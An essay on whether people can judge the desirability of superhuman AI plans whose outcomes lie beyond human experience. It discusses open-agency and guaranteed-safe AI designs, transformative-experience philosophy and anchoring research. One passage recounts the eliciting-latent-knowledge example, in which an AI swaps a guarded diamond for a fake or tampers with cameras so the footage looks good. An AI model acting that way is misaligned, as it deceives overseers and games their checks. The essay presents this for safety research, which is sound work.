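# Judging whether the outcomes of superhuman plans are desirable when they lie beyond human experience

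## Predicting what a plan will do and judging whether it is good

Anyone who has to approve a plan needs a prediction of what will happen if people carry it out and an evaluation of whether that result is desirable. In everyday life people rarely need to separate the two, because most plans lead to situations like ones they have already lived through, and a good description of the result is enough to show them whether they like it. Advanced AI gives a reason to separate them. A system far more able than any human might design a plan whose results it can forecast well, but which leads to a world so unlike any people have lived in that past experience gives little guide to its value. Such a world is a radically novel outcome. The reviewers, who must approve or reject the plan beforehand, could then know exactly what the planner (the AI system) was offering them and still be unable to say whether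 they wanted it.

Much work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, assumes that people recognize what they want when they see it. That assumption is safe enough for a program that sorts mail, but it becomes doubtful as the tasks grow, and they are growing quickly. In May 2026 Nora Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, had rebuilt on its own a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. People can test a program against a description of what it should do, but to test a plan that would remake a society, someone must first describe what the plan should achieve.

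### A bridge and a forty-year plan

In January 1988 the voters of Prince Edward Island, a Canadian province that depended on ferries, decided whether they wanted a fixed link to the mainland. Engineers could predict much of what the link would do. Supporters expected reliable transport for exporters and tourists. Opponents feared damage to the strait and to the island's way of life. About 59 per cent voted in favour, and a bridge opened in 1997.

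Even if both sides had accepted a single forecast, down to the number of cars each August, they would have kept arguing about island life, because a traffic count does not determine how much a quiet road is worth. But the islanders were well placed to have that argument. They knew the ferries and the tourists, and anyone who wondered what a fixed link does to an island could drive around Cape Breton Island, which a causeway had connected to mainland Nova Scotia since 1955.

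Suppose a planner proposes a forty-year series of medical, technical and social changes, after which people no longer age, can share memories directly with one another, and live in households of hundreds. The planner will forecast anything the reviewers ask about, including how many people die each year and of what, how often they share memories and with whom, and how many leave their household and where they go. To isolate the question of whether the outcome is good, we assume that the reviewers trust the forecasts with good reason, and that the planner is honest, so it neither conceals anything nor words its answers to win approval. Real systems may be both unreliable and dishonest, and a large part of AI safety research is about these problems.

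Suppose the planner forecasts that nine in ten residents will call themselves content. The plan will have shaped those residents, and the reviewers still have to decide how much their answers should count. They can't visit an existing example to help them decide.

Decision theory keeps prediction and evaluation in separate terms. In the standard formula, the expected utility of a plan *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*),

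where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if people carry out the plan, and u(*o*) is a number for how much they value that outcome. A forecaster works on p. A perfect forecaster would put probability 1 on a single outcome *o*\*, and the formula would shrink to EU(*a*) = u(*o*\*). All the uncertainty about events has then gone, and the decision rests entirely on a number that the forecast does not contain. The islanders could fill in that number roughly, by comparison with lives they knew. A reviewer of the forty-year plan may not be able to say whether it is positive.

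### Designs that leave the choice to people

The difficulty matters in practice because several proposals for using very capable AI safely depend on people choosing between plans before any system acts. Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed one of them, the open agency model, as an alternative to a single agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and then acts. In an open agency, people state a goal as a prompt. Generative models return a variety of plans, most of which are discarded, and other models criticize and compare them. Separate agents then carry out the selected plan in increments, under budgets and schedules, while monitors report back so that the plan can change. Drexler separates these roles without limiting competence, so an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler gives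 the choice among plans to people, with AI advisers to identify problems and clarify trade-offs.

On this model, people judge a shortlist of plans with commentary. Drexler's examples are a factory, a communication system and a new drug. For these, the commentary gives people most of what they need to choose, because they already know what they want from such things. For the forty-year plan, an adviser could point out that shared memory brings people closer and reduces their privacy. That clarifies the trade-off, but the reviewer must still decide how much privacy to give up for the closeness, and nobody has experienced either that closeness or that loss of privacy. Revising the plan along the way helps only if people can tell from the early results whether to go on.

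*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft by the software engineer David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) that he has since replaced, gives people a more elaborate role. Some AI services build a predictive model of the world from scientific data, while others find out what human stakeholders consider desirable. Human representatives first agree on which principles and intended outcomes are open to negotiation. Programs called elicitors then help people express their wishes in the world model's formal language. Some elicitors look for futures that satisfy every recorded wish but that people would strongly disapprove of, to find out what people forgot to say. A bargaining solver works out how much each stakeholder would value each candidate policy and picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other policy would serve one party better without serving another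 worse. Finally, the stakeholders read reports on that policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide by some collective rule, such as a weighted majority vote, whether to put it into effect.

So people exercise judgement at every stage: when they set the agenda, state their wishes, react to the elicitors' counterexamples, and vote. Each time they need either a preference they can report or a reaction they can rely on. The solver needs utilities to bargain on a representative's behalf. If she has no view of what shared memory would be worth, its utility for her will be either missing or made up.

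davidad did not think highly of unaided human judgement either. In the discussion under the draft he took up the question of why people should not simply evaluate outcomes in their usual informal way, and answered that their ways of doing so are "buggy and inconsistent", both between people and within one person. He wanted instead a formal property that, if it holds, limits some of the worst things that could happen and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as resources for everyone at no less than their previous standard of living. He compared it to the way laws have drawn bright lines around definite wrongs. This is a much lighter demand, since people can agree on a floor without ranking the strange futures above it. By the same token the floor does not help them to rank those futures. The forty-year plan could clear it easily, and so could a plan that left society much as it is. For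 davidad's purpose, which was to get the world through a period of acute danger from AI, that may be enough. It is not enough for someone deciding whether to abolish ageing and the small household.

The work continued in ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. In the programme's first thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another one within agreed specifications, and said that teams of humans must audit the world models the gatekeeper relies on. ARIA (2024) called for proposals on how diverse groups of stakeholders could deliberate together about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk. The programme has since turned towards cybersecurity, with Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical adviser, but it still lists whose wishes go into a specification as a question to address. Ammann hopes for specifications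 that reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Endorsement on reflection is approval that a person would still give after understanding what they approve.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs that share three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces assurance that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. A sound proof from such a verifier can show that the forty-year plan will produce households of hundreds with a probability above 99 per cent, but not whether anyone should have asked for them. Ammann argues more generally that as verification scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to understand and audit these.

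### Why truthful answers are not enough

Reviewers may not be able to learn enough to judge a plan by questioning the planner, because getting true answers from a capable AI system is itself a hard problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known statement of this problem. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system searches for sequences of actions that it predicts will lead to camera footage that looks good to people. In some of those sequences, the diamond is replaced with a fake or the camera is tampered with, and the footage looks just as good. The prediction model must in some sense contain information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage. The problem is to train it to report the tampering when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

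Assuming that a planner is honest means assuming that somebody has solved this problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that much would remain to be solved even then. They aim for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting true answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking, where anyone who understood the situation would agree on the answer. "Is the diamond there?" is such a question. They say that "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far outside the scope. They see a further obstacle with very long-term futures, because the evaluator would need facts that narrow answers cannot explain and concepts that people do not yet have. For example, deciding whether an alien form of life is morally valuable might take concepts, and a clarity about them, that nobody now has.

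Asking more questions would not help in that case. Reviewers could ask whether the creatures avoid damage, whether they store records of their past, and whether their parts exchange signals, and get a true answer each time. They still could not judge whether the plan is good, because they do not know which of these features makes a living thing matter, or whether the feature that does is on their list.

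Another case in the same work shows how a true answer can leave the questioner's ideas unchanged. Suppose an AI system knows that viruses cause influenza, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. The best narrow answer, according to Christiano and colleagues, is yes, because the pattern the overseers call miasma has a real cause. The answer doesn't deceive them, but they learn nothing about viruses from it. A reviewer of the forty-year plan who asks whether people will still have private lives may be in the same position. People who pass memories around a household of three hundred may no longer distinguish between what is private and what isn't, and an honest yes or no would apply a present-day idea of privacy to their lives.

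Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think there is a good chance that narrow answers will suffice. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to delegates, usually their own future selves. They also argue that in a world that is going well, there should be no borderline cases of whether people are safe. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. This has merit as a safety rule, but it is severe when applied to the forty-year plan. It is arguably a borderline case whether a woman who carries the memories of two hundred others is still the person who joined the household. A reviewer who took that as a warning sign would reject the plan without having found out whether it was good.

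Asking the planner to predict the reviewers' own verdict still leaves them with a question of evaluation, because their verdict may depend on the conditions under which they review the plan. An honest planner might correctly predict that 80 per cent of them would approve after a week of briefings and 30 per cent after a year. To choose between these figures, the reviewers must decide which conditions help people understand the plan and which merely tire them out or wear down their resistance.

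### Missing facts, missing experience and unsettled preferences

A reviewer who says she doesn't know whether the forty-year plan is good could mean several things. She may lack facts, such as whether someone can take back a memory after sharing it, or whether children choose their household. An honest planner with reliable forecasts can supply these facts, provided that the reviewer has the concepts to ask the questions and understand the answers.

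She may instead lack experience. Even if she has learned everything a description can convey about shared memory, including how it works and how it affects quarrels, grief and sleep, she still does not know what it is like to remember a stranger's childhood as vividly as her own. Her opinion of the plan may depend on that. More forecasts would not give her this knowledge. She might gain it by living that way, but doing so might also change what she cares about.

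Or she may have no settled preference. Ask her whether a marriage ought to be able to last three hundred years. She may lean one way on Monday and the other on Thursday, or follow the wording of the question, because nothing in her life has ever required a view on the matter. Further inquiry into her wishes would then have nothing to uncover. A preference would have to form, and the circumstances in which it formed would help to determine what it was. (Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts whether it is even meaningful to ask what ants would want from possibilities they cannot understand.)

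In the formula for expected utility, missing facts leave the probabilities p uncertain. If the reviewer lacks only experience of the outcome *o*\*, its utility u(*o*\*) may have a definite value that she cannot yet work out. But if her preference is unsettled, u(*o*\*) has no definite value, no matter how good the forecast is.

These three conditions can be hard for a reviewer to tell apart, because each feels like being unsure. It is easy to treat the wrong one, for instance by sending more briefing papers to someone who has read enough but has no view. A reviewer with a deadline will usually give an answer in any of the three. If she rates life in a household of hundreds 7 out of 10, a bargaining solver will use that rating the same way whether she was convinced or guessing.

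## Choosing an experience whose value cannot be known beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul concluded that the usual method of rational choice fails, even for a chooser who has the facts, when an option would teach her something she can learn only by taking it. Paul was considering people's decisions about their own lives, such as whether to have a child. Other philosophers have since proposed several ways to choose rationally in such cases, but most require something the forty-year plan lacks, such as people who have already lived under it.

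### The vampire and the parent

In Paul's best-known case, someone has until midnight to decide whether to become a vampire, and she will not get a second chance. She has toured castles in Romania and talked to Dracula's followers, who are charming and love their lives. A friend who used to be disgusted by the idea of drinking blood has become a vampire and recommends it, but says that only a vampire can understand why. As Paul explained in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), she knows as much as any human can but still does not know what being a vampire will be like. She also has some reason to distrust her witnesses, because the bite may have altered what they want.

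The argument starts from the rule that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which requires her to assign a value to every outcome. Paul adds that in many personal decisions, an outcome's value depends on what it would be like for the chooser to live it. This *subjective value* covers more than pleasure and pain, since beliefs, emotions and desires also shape what an experience is like. The chooser finds it by imagining living the outcome. But imagination draws on past experience, and she has nothing to draw on for an experience of a truly new kind. She therefore cannot assign that outcome a value or compare it with the alternative.

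Paul holds that becoming a parent has the same structure as Dracula's offer. A healthy, financially secure woman with a willing partner might try to weigh her present life against life with a child. She can look up the costs and ask her friends about the joys, but on Paul's view she cannot know what her bond with her own child will be like until the child exists, when it is too late to choose.

The argument concerns two kinds of change, which can occur separately. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person what that kind of experience is like, which she could not have learned any other way. Tasting durian for the first time does this but leaves her otherwise much the same. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts Derek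 Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will cost him his ideals, and tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses them. As a child of the aristocracy, he presumably has a fair idea of what being rich is like, but he worries about how it will change him.

Paul reserves the term *transformative experience* for cases that combine the two, and thinks that the new knowledge often causes the change in the person. A mother discovers what it is like to love her child, and this reorders her priorities around that love. So before the birth, she cannot assign a value to the outcome, and she does not know whether to judge it by her present preferences or the ones she will acquire.

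### Where critics resist the argument

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, points out that Paul's objection applies to a version of decision theory in which utilities are real mental quantities and a rational person consults them before acting. Some theorists instead start with a person's preferences between actions and derive the utilities from those. Others assess only the choice and ignore the reasoning behind it. They would count carrying an umbrella as rational if it maximizes expected utility, even if the person's reason, in Pettigrew's example, is to dress as much like Mary Poppins as possible. These approaches may save decision theory from the objection, but they do little to help a reviewer, who has to work out what she prefers and will probably have to explain it to other people.

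Critics have also questioned how much weight to give to what an outcome feels like. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, Bykvist (2015) notes that someone may refuse to become a vampire because it is immoral, or become a doctor to cure the illness that killed a sister. Paul accepts that such choices can be rational but focuses on decisions that depend on what life would be like. In a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) defends this focus by arguing that the unknown subjective value might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the chooser knows. A reviewer of the forty-year plan who believes that nobody should have access to a child's memories can reject it on principle. Another, who wants to know whether the closeness would make up for the lost privacy, is in the position Paul describes.

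In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) denies that only becoming a parent can teach someone what parenthood is like, and offers her own life as evidence. She had sometimes felt like a parent towards a sister seven years younger, and had come to love a baby she watched a close friend raise. When she had a child herself, the love felt much as she had imagined. Paul's reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that parenthood may then not have been transformative for Harman, because the relevant experience had come earlier. This reply is consistent, but it makes the scope of the argument depend on each person's history. It also suggests that the argument is strongest for experiences least like any the person has already had. Someone who has lived in a monastery or a large boarding school can begin to imagine a household of hundreds.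 Remembering another person's childhood from the inside is more like gaining a new sense, where even Paul's critics find imagination least helpful.

### Learning the value from people who have been there

Even if Paul is right that the chooser cannot know what the outcome is like, she may still be able to know how good it is. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues for this, and its main example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Thousands have gone in, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. A newcomer has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she will be glad she went in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough about how bad it is to turn down an offer of a few dollars to undergo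 it.

Dougherty and colleagues add two sources of evidence, behaviour and resemblance. People who see a dog racing about on a beach with its tail wagging can conclude that it is having a good time, though they have no idea what it is like to be a dog. A person who dislikes soy sauce and anchovies has reason to expect that she will dislike Vegemite, which is also intensely salty and savoury.

On their diagnosis, Paul's examples run together two kinds of ignorance. A person may not know what a particular experience is like, or she may not know which of several experiences she will have. The vampire's recruit might come to enjoy chicken blood or might be revolted by it, and this is ordinary uncertainty, for which decision theory exists. Pettigrew shows how to handle it when the witnesses disagree. Someone who is thinking of adopting a child learns that 30 per cent of parents value parenthood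 at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. She treats these as possible facts about herself and sets her probabilities to match. Supposing that her application is sure to succeed, the expected value of applying is

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

If she values staying childless at 0, she should narrowly decide against it.

Sarah Moss objects that the chooser may not know that these percentages apply to her. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who intends to decline one, or who is undecided, does not know that she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous experience. With parenthood, it may not even be clear which traits divide the groups. Moss holds that people should act on what they know, so she concludes that such statistics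 cannot support a rational choice. Pettigrew rejects this defence of Paul, partly because it loses much of what makes Paul's challenge distinctive. A reliable planner would also weaken Moss's objection, because it could forecast how a particular reviewer would respond, and the reviewer would not have to guess which group she belonged to.

Paul's own reply is that someone who decides to have a child because statistics predict satisfaction lacks *authenticity*, because she has handed over a decision that she ought to make from her own perspective. In Paul's example, Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, but she stays childless because the data suggest otherwise. Paul finds this bizarre and thinks that Sally gives up her autonomy. Bykvist disagrees, since Sally wants to be happy and is using relevant evidence about how to be. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that the disagreement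 rests on an ambiguity. A decision can be first-personal because the chooser imagines the outcome from the inside, or because she is trying to satisfy her own desires. Relying on testimony rules out the first, but authenticity seems to require only the second. Villiger reports that Paul makes an exception for very strong evidence, accepting that someone can authentically refuse heroin because of the scientific evidence, without imagining what it would be like.

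A different objection to testimony, and one that is harder to answer, is that the experience may have changed the people who report on it. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) gives the example of a frontal lobotomy. If everyone who has had one is content afterwards, and experts predict the same for you, nobody would take this as a good reason to have the operation, because it produces the contentment by changing the patient. Likewise, vampires' reports show that people who become vampires are happy as vampires, but it is not obvious why that should matter to a human who does not want to be one. By contrast, nothing suggests that the Mystery Closet changes its customers' values, so their reports are about an experience that someone like the newcomer would enjoy.

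Accurate forecasts would remove most of the uncertainty about which experience a reviewer will have and allow her to predict how she will rate it, but they would not answer the lobotomy objection. Bykvist reaches a similar view of Paul's book as a whole, concluding that transformative choices are hard mainly because they change people's deepest values, and much less because people cannot imagine the new life in every detail.

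### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes a way to choose rationally whether to have children or take up a new life. Someone considering parenthood asks whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, rather than whether being a parent would be better than being childless. She can answer the first question beforehand. She can rationally choose parenthood if she values the discovery for its own sake, however it turns out, and can rationally refuse if she prefers to remain the person she is, even when experts assure her that she would be happier as a parent.

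This answer has won few supporters. Bykvist says that he does not care about such discoveries, and doubts that this makes him irrational. Villiger records a dilemma about what sort of value discovery has. If its value lies in what discovering feels like, the chooser cannot know it beforehand either. If it lies elsewhere, Paul needs to explain why an unknown and possibly terrible experience could not outweigh it, having argued that such an experience could outweigh other values. Discovery also fails to decide between two options that are both transformative, because each would reveal something. (Agnes Callard proposes that people instead work towards values that they so far only half understand.)

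Curiosity seems an even weaker reason when other people bear the result. A parent who had a child purely to find out what it was like would have overlooked the child's interests. Similarly, a panel that approved the forty-year plan out of curiosity would be changing everyone else's lives to satisfy its own curiosity.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

If a choice will change what a person cares about, she might try to give all her selves a say. Pettigrew develops this idea in the book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treating one person's successive selves as if they were members of a group that has to decide together. Each self *k* has a utility function u_k, and the person gives each self a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to one. The group's utility for an outcome is the weighted sum

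U(*o*) = Σ w_k · u_k(*o*).

She then calculates expected utility as usual, using her present probabilities. She represents her uncertainty about which future self she will become by adding possible states of the world, as in the case of the adoptive parent.

The result depends heavily on the weights. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* discusses a case from the book in which Fernando can sign up irrevocably for a scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign up now, but knows that once retired he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose the present Fernando values the scheme at 10 and staying out at 4, while the retired Fernando values them at 2 and 9. With equal weights, the scheme scores 6 and staying out scores 6.5, so he should stay out. With weights of 0.6 for the present Fernando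 and 0.4 for the retired one, the scores are 6.8 and 6, so he should sign up.

Burri objects that the only rational constraint Pettigrew places on these weights is on their sum, so the theory cannot tell Fernando what to do. Pettigrew does advise on which weights are reasonable, including giving more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to one's present ones. Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, who now prefers the portraits but will later prefer to give to charity. Weighting by closeness favours the portraits, though many people would say her later values are better and deserve more weight.

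The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Paul. The first is that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like strangers whose interests she must balance, when her problem was how to relate to a future that is supposed to be her own. The second is that the method assumes the utilities of different selves are on a common scale, so that a 9 for the retired Fernando means as much as a 9 for the present one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that comparing selves in this way resembles the old problem of comparing how much different people gain or lose.

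Even one self's utilities can be difficult to measure. The usual method, as Randell (2023) describes it in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, infers them from gambles. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 10 for the best, a third outcome gets 7.5 if someone is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst. Randell argues that this method fails when risk is part of what makes an experience worthwhile, as it is for mountaineers and, she thinks, for many people who choose to transform their lives.

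The forty-year plan makes the choice of weights more troubling, because it would abolish ageing. Suppose a forty-year-old reviewer would live to eight hundred under the plan. If she weighted every year equally, her life so far would count for 5 per cent, and the years shaped by the plan for nearly all the rest. A plan that lengthened lives enough could therefore win approval from selves it had created. If she favoured selves close to her present one, she would tend to reject any deep change, even for the better. Someone has to choose the weights before doing the sum, which requires already having a view about whose values should count.

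### Possibilities the chooser cannot list

All these methods assume that the chooser can at least list what might happen. In *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* (2022), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that a person facing a transformative choice does not know all the possible outcomes, let alone which one she will get. Coming to see possibilities that one could not list before is called *awareness growth*, and Villiger notes that economists and decision theorists have studied it for decades. Someone thinking of emigrating may list better wages, worse weather and loneliness, but it may never occur to her that she could turn out to be funnier in her second language.

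Although she cannot name the missing possibilities, she can expect that there are some. She can therefore add a *catch-all* to her list, an entry that stands for whatever she has not thought of. The difficulty is to put a value on it. Steele and Stefánsson's solution is to ask how she would value it if she were more aware. She may have opinions about this without knowing what she would be aware of, in the same way that someone who has not read a contract may have an opinion about whether her lawyer will tell her to sign it. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the ways in which her more aware self might value outcomes, and let P(v_i) be the probability that she now gives to each. The value of outcome *o* to her today is then

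v(*o*) = Σ P(v_i) · v_i(*o*).

This is a *reflection principle*, which links a person's present attitude to the attitudes she expects to have later. A similar principle holds for beliefs. If a patient thinks tomorrow's test is equally likely to leave her 90 per cent or 30 per cent confident that she is well, she should be 60 per cent confident today.

Suppose that the patient is offered a new way of life and values her present one at 10. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that her more aware self would value the new life at +50, and a 0.4 chance that it would value it at −20. Its value today is

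0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−20) = 30 − 8 = 22.

Since 22 is more than 10, she should accept. She does not need to be very confident of the good verdict, because accepting is the better choice as long as the probability of that verdict is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. So she can choose rationally even though she cannot say what she would find, provided that she has grounds for the probabilities. How earlier surprises turned out for her might provide some.

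The principle holds only if the later self has lost nothing relevant that the present self knows and reasons at least as well, and if the present self can give probabilities to the later verdicts. Most importantly, the later self must care about the same basic things and differ only in seeing more of what the outcome contains. Her verdict then deserves deference because it is the present self's own verdict with a fuller view. By contrast, if a drug were certain to make someone love counting blades of grass, her future self would value a lifetime of it at +50, but this would give her no reason to value such a life at +50 today.

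The forty-year plan breaks this condition. People who live for decades in households of hundreds and remember one another's lives will learn a great deal that reviewers cannot now imagine, but they will also come to want different things. Suppose the +50 in the example is the rating of a contented resident, and that a person who understood the new life just as well, but kept a present-day reviewer's values, would put it at −5. Suppose also that the −20 would stay the same. The sum becomes

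0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−20) = −11,

and the reviewer should keep what she has. Forecasts of what residents will say supply the 50. They cannot supply the −5, because the plan never produces anyone with a resident's understanding and a reviewer's values.

Some changes of values are distortions, but others may be improvements. A father who comes to care about his daughter's happiness more than his own career has arguably noticed something that was important all along, while a lobotomy patient who stops caring about anything has not. If Paul is right that learning what an experience is like often causes the change in values, reviewers cannot sort the good changes from the bad by asking whether learning produced them. They have to judge which new values are improvements using only their present values.

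### When a whole society is transformed

Paul's vampires at least exist in the story, and the recruit can question them. Nobody has lived under the forty-year plan. An honest planner could forecast what residents would tell her, and this would be a kind of testimony, but it would come from people whom the plan had formed. Harman's version of the mystery case has a safeguard that is missing here. She imagines a box that people are glad to have opened, and specifies that they do not seem deluded and appear to be living more fulfilling lives. An onlooker who has not opened the box can check this by her own standards. If a plan changes everyone, no such onlooker remains. (How far people can learn about their own future feelings from other people's reports is also an empirical question, which psychologists have tested.)

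Refusing also has different consequences. A woman who decides against having children keeps roughly the life she knows, and Paul describes her decision as one to go on being her present self. But a man who refuses to share memories when nearly everyone around him has accepted loses the life he knew, because his friends have moved into households that he cannot fully join. They settle quarrels by exchanging memories, so he may come to seem secretive. Living as an outsider in that society would also be a new kind of experience, and it might change him as much as joining would. He therefore no longer has the familiar option, valued at 10 in the worked example, to compare with joining. Only a collective refusal could preserve that option, and it would deny the new life to people who wanted it.

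Reviewers would also be deciding for children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such choices to the decision some parents of deaf children face over cochlear implants, which doctors ideally fit before age three. Whichever way the parents decide, the child grows up with the other life foreign to them, and may be unable to say whether it would have been better. Under the plan, a whole generation would be in this position and would go on to raise the next one.

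The simulated residents would probably be glad of how they had grown up, but Harman explains why such gladness is weak evidence. Parents can reasonably be glad that a child they love exists even if their lives would have gone better without the child. A person who grew up deaf can reasonably be glad to be who she is, but this doesn't show that a cure in childhood would have left her worse off. Harman does not think that all testimony suffers from this bias, and suggests asking people what their judgement rests on. A planner could ask its simulated residents the same question. If they answered that they would not want to be anyone else, reviewers would learn that they were attached to their lives, whereas an answer that nobody in their household had ever grieved alone would at least give reviewers a reason to weigh for themselves.

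## Whether human preferences extend to radically new worlds

Testimony from simulated residents, weighted selves and catch-alls all depend on a reviewer, or some later version of her, having a preference to consult. She may not have one about a world as strange as the one in the forty-year plan.

### Incomplete and constructed preferences

Economists usually assume that people's preferences are *complete*, meaning that given any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Her preferences are *incomplete* if neither is true for some pair of outcomes. Incompleteness can look like indifference, but we can distinguish them by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two train seats will take whichever comes with a free coffee. A reviewer who cannot choose between her present life and the forty-year plan would probably still be unable to choose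 after such a small improvement to either.

One way to represent a person's incomplete preferences is to give her several utility functions and say that she prefers one outcome to another only if every function scores it higher. Suppose a reviewer has one function that emphasizes closeness and another that emphasizes privacy, and her present life scores 10 on both. The forty-year plan scores 14 on the closeness function and 6 on the privacy function, so she has no preference between the plan and her present life. She still has no preference if an improvement raises the plan's scores to 15 and 7. But she prefers her present life to a plan that scores 4 and 2, so she can reject some plans even though she cannot rank them all.

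If she picks either option whenever she has no preference, a series of such choices can leave her worse off. Suppose she accepts the forty-year plan, and years later can return to something like her old life, but with worse hospitals. Both functions score her old life at 10 and this new one at 9. She has no preference between the new life and the plan, so she may accept again, and would then be worse off by both functions than when she started. The forty-year plan is itself a series of changes, so its reviewers would need to keep track of what they had already given up.

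When a reviewer states a preference, it may be one she already had or one she formed when asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* illustrates the difference with a joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler told about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, people construct them as they answer. Asking in different ways gives some evidence of which kind a preference is, because careful methods should all find roughly the same preference if it already exists, while a constructed one may depend on the method.

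### Prices for an unpleasant sound

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports experiments in which people put a price on something that has no market price. In one, 132 people, mostly MIT students, listened through headphones to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. The experimenters asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. A control group heard no figure. Over nine rounds, everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. In each round a computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had asked for less heard the sound and received the computer's price, so people did best by stating their true minimum.

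Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Hearing the sound repeatedly did not close the gap. Yet people's prices rose in an orderly way with the length of the sound, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 and 66 for 60. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*.

They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, and that their existing preferences don't settle on a price within it. An irrelevant number can then influence the first answer, which becomes a precedent for later ones. This matters for davidad's elicitors, the programs that help people express their wishes formally. Suppose an elicitor first asks a reviewer whether she would join a household of three hundred in return for 10 extra years of life, and asks her colleague the same about 200 years. Both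 might then demand more years for larger households and fewer for smaller ones. A consistency check would find nothing wrong with either set of answers, although the opening question had determined how many years each person demanded.

In a version with larger payments, participants used digits of their own social security numbers as the first figure. People with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and people with high numbers asked for $5.76. But when they ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the number made no detectable difference. They seem to have had a view about how annoying the sound was, but not about how many dollars would make up for it. By analogy, a reviewer might reliably say that losing privacy would be worse than losing her garden and still have no basis for scoring the plan out of 10. But Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec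 report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The two anchored groups asked for 20 and 25 cents. In percentage terms this difference was about half as large as the original, and it could be due to chance. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the results were too noisy to rule out a large effect, because nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less and had little room to fall. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds that anchors have a large effect on judgements in general, but a smaller effect or none when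 the anchor is a random number or people have money at stake. Both conditions held in the experiment with social security numbers.

The original data from the first sound experiment are lost. That has become more of a concern since Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reported in September 2026 that a journal had withdrawn a paper Ariely co-wrote in 2002, after analysts found evidence of tampering with its data. This was his second retraction, and although neither retracted paper concerned the sound experiments, the independent replications now deserve more weight than the original figures.

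### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The evidence for *preference reversals* is stronger, because they persisted when sceptical economists tried hard to eliminate them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of bets with similar average returns. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a lower chance of a large one. The students chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier one. Most never described a preference as slight, so they were not simply indifferent.

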